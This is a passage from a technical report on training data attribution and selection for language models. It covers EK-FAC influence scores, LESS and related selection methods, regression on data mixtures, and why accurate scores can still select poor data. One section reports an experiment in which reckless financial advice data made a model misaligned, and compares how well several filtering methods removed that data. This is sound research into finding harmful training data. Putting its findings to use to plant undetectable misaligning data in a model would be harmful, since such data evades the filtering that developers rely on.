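Doubling the weight of examples that supposedly teach refusal made the model slightly less safe on both tests. Rewriting them so that they complied did much more damage than rewriting random examples, although on a third test rewriting random examples did nearly as much (0.346, compared with 0.334). Rewriting them so that they refused roughly halved the model's score on a test of over-refusal.

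So the scores located prompts that matter for the behaviour but failed at the prediction they were built to make. The success of rewriting suggests that EK-FAC is a good search tool, but it can't support the influence formula, because rewriting changes the gradient itself. EK-FAC even had an advantage over a search by internal representation, which tended to pick examples whose responses already abstained, leaving little to rewrite.

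Deletion may have had weak effects because it made little difference which examples were deleted, which left the scores with nothing to predict. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, reported on seven behaviours that appeared when they fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 model on 25,000 examples, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, with a language model acting as a judge, and with methods based on activations. Except for refusal, removing the top 10% or 25% and retraining generally changed the behaviour no more than removing the same number at random.

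Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word like "feelings", yet removing 10% of the data, chosen for this behaviour, had no effect on it. Training on coding problems alone brought out all of the seven behaviours except refusal to some degree. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of them and that almost any fine-tuning data would elicit them. If so, removing any tenth of the data would have almost no effect, even if a perfect method chose it.

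They also ran a check where the cause of the misalignment was known. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless ones, which made it misaligned, and then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Share of removed examples that were bad | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
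| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe (a classifier on activations) | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 97% | 0.0% |

The judge did best, by reading the text. EK-FAC was hardly better than random removal, although it found slightly more of the bad examples than the activation method did. Some bad examples probably matter much more than others, so the number a method finds is a poor guide to the effect of removing them.

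### Choosing examples for fine-tuning

Developers also use the scores to select training data. A developer has a large pool of instructions and responses and a few examples of the target task, but can train on only a small share of the pool. The modern line of gradient-based methods starts with LESS, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024. LESS briefly trains the model on a random part of the pool, then computes a compressed gradient for every candidate, adjusted for the Adam optimizer. It keeps the candidates whose gradients are closest in direction to those of the target examples. LESS doesn't use an inverse Hessian, so it is closer to TracIn than to an influence function.

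Influence-based selection is usually compared with random selection and several text-similarity methods, all choosing the same amount of data (*Learn More, Forget Less*, 2025). BM25 ranks candidates by shared words, DSIR favours those with similar short word sequences, and RDS compares the model's internal representations. In the original LESS experiments, which selected 5% of the pool, LESS beat random selection by roughly 2 to 5 percentage points, while the text-similarity methods gained much less. LESS often matched or beat training on the whole pool.

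Later comparisons are more mixed. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) separated how methods represent examples from how they select them. A subset's similarity to the target consistently predicted the trained model's performance only when examples were represented by gradients. Combining gradients with a rule that selects training examples for each target example in turn often gave the best average results when few examples were selected. But no method was best in every case, and the gains shrank as more examples were selected. Some of that shrinkage is inevitable because large selections from the same pool must overlap. For example, two selections that each keep 80% of the pool must share at least 60% of it.

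However, *OnceSelect* (2026) points out that RDS and its successor RDS+ remain competitive on very large pools, where calculating a gradient for every example in each new training setup takes too much compute. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) adds that gradient rankings can change when the same content is worded differently, and combines these rankings with a ranking by meaning.

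Other successors change what the gradients measure or how they are combined. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) selects examples based on how their gradients shrink and fluctuate during fine-tuning. On two sets of 52,000 instructions, training converged faster on the 5–15% it selected than on data chosen by competing filters. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues, 2026) rewards similarity to the target and penalizes similarity between the chosen examples. With 0.5% of the data, this method matched or exceeded full-data training on Mistral-7B. It also generates synthetic examples to fill gaps in the selection, so the result isn't due to selection alone.

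The penalty makes an example's value depend on the other examples in the set, and it helped more as the budget shrank. This fits the fine-tuning experiment by Heo and colleagues, in which data selected by individual influence scores was worse than randomly selected data until the researchers added a term for pairs of examples.

Gains from pruning bad data tend to be smaller. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* used conjugate gradient to find harmful examples among human judgments of summaries. Retraining without them raised the reward model's accuracy by 1.5%.

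### Regression on data mixtures

For pretraining, developers usually choose proportions of broad sources, such as web pages, code and books, instead of individual examples. They can fit a surrogate for this choice to real training runs if the runs are small. RegMix, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains 512 models with 1 million parameters on random mixtures, fits a regression that predicts the loss from the proportions, and uses the mixture with the best predicted loss for a much larger model. In their test, that mixture did better than 64 others at 1 billion parameters.

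Liu and colleagues compared a linear regression with LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees and can represent nonlinear effects. LightGBM ranked new mixtures more accurately for both the small models and the 1-billion-parameter models.

There is a further problem with linear regression for this purpose. If $r_k$ is the proportion of source $k$, the prediction is

$$\beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k r_k, \qquad \sum_k r_k = 1.$$

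A linear model's prediction is always lowest at $r_k = 1$ for the source with the smallest coefficient. Minimizing the prediction therefore means training on a single source, however many sources are useful. The model can rank random mixtures quite well and still be badly wrong about the best one.

A nonlinear formula can also have this defect. *Data Mixing Laws*, by Ye and colleagues (2024), predicts the loss on one kind of text as a constant plus a multiple of $\exp(\sum_k t_k r_k)$. The exponential always rises with the sum inside it, so the best mixture for a single target is again a single source. A balanced mixture can be best only when the developer adds up the losses on several kinds of text.

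These results favour nonlinear predictors, but they don't measure interaction in this report's sense, because a source can have diminishing returns without interacting with any other source. Doubling a source from 5% to 10%, for example, usually helps more than doubling its tokens again would. Diminishing returns cause no error in a linear surrogate when each task is either included or left out, but they do when proportions vary continuously.

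### Why good selection and good prediction can come apart

A simple case shows that neither ability guarantees the other. Suppose a pool has 1,000 training examples. Ten of them each lower the target loss by 3 units, and the other 990 each raise or lower it by 1. Their effects add without interactions or noise, and each example enters a random subset with probability 1/2.

Method A gives the ten best examples their correct scores and everything else a score of zero. Method B scores almost everything correctly but mistakes ten harmful examples for the best in the pool, with scores of −4 instead of +1. For scores $\tau_k$ and true effects $\beta_k$, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual losses is

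$$\frac{\sum_k \beta_k\tau_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k \beta_k^2 \sum_k \tau_k^2}}.$$

| Method | Correlation with retraining | Ten examples it would select |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.29 | The ten best |
| B | 0.89 | Ten harmful ones |

A method can predict results well but select data poorly, because selection depends only on the extremes of the ranking. Errors are more common there, since an example can reach the top by being overrated. Prediction depends on the whole pool, because many small effects add up to most of the variation between random subsets. This difference may explain why the linear surrogate predicted robot-task results better than influence functions but chose worse tasks.

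Redundancy is another reason accurate scores can lead to a poor selection. A method may accurately predict the effect of removing 1% of the data, which leaves nearly everything the model needs, but a developer who keeps only the top 5% removes the other 95%. If the top-ranked examples all contain the same information, the selection fails even though every score was correct for the full dataset.

Conversely, a method can select good data without estimating any effect of retraining. Fine-tuning for a task works better when the data has the right subject, language and format, which text similarity or a language model judge can often recognise. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Methods based on gradients, internal representations, text embeddings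 and shared words ranked the full training data quite differently. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that such methods can still perform similarly in practice because they agree often enough on which of two examples matters more.
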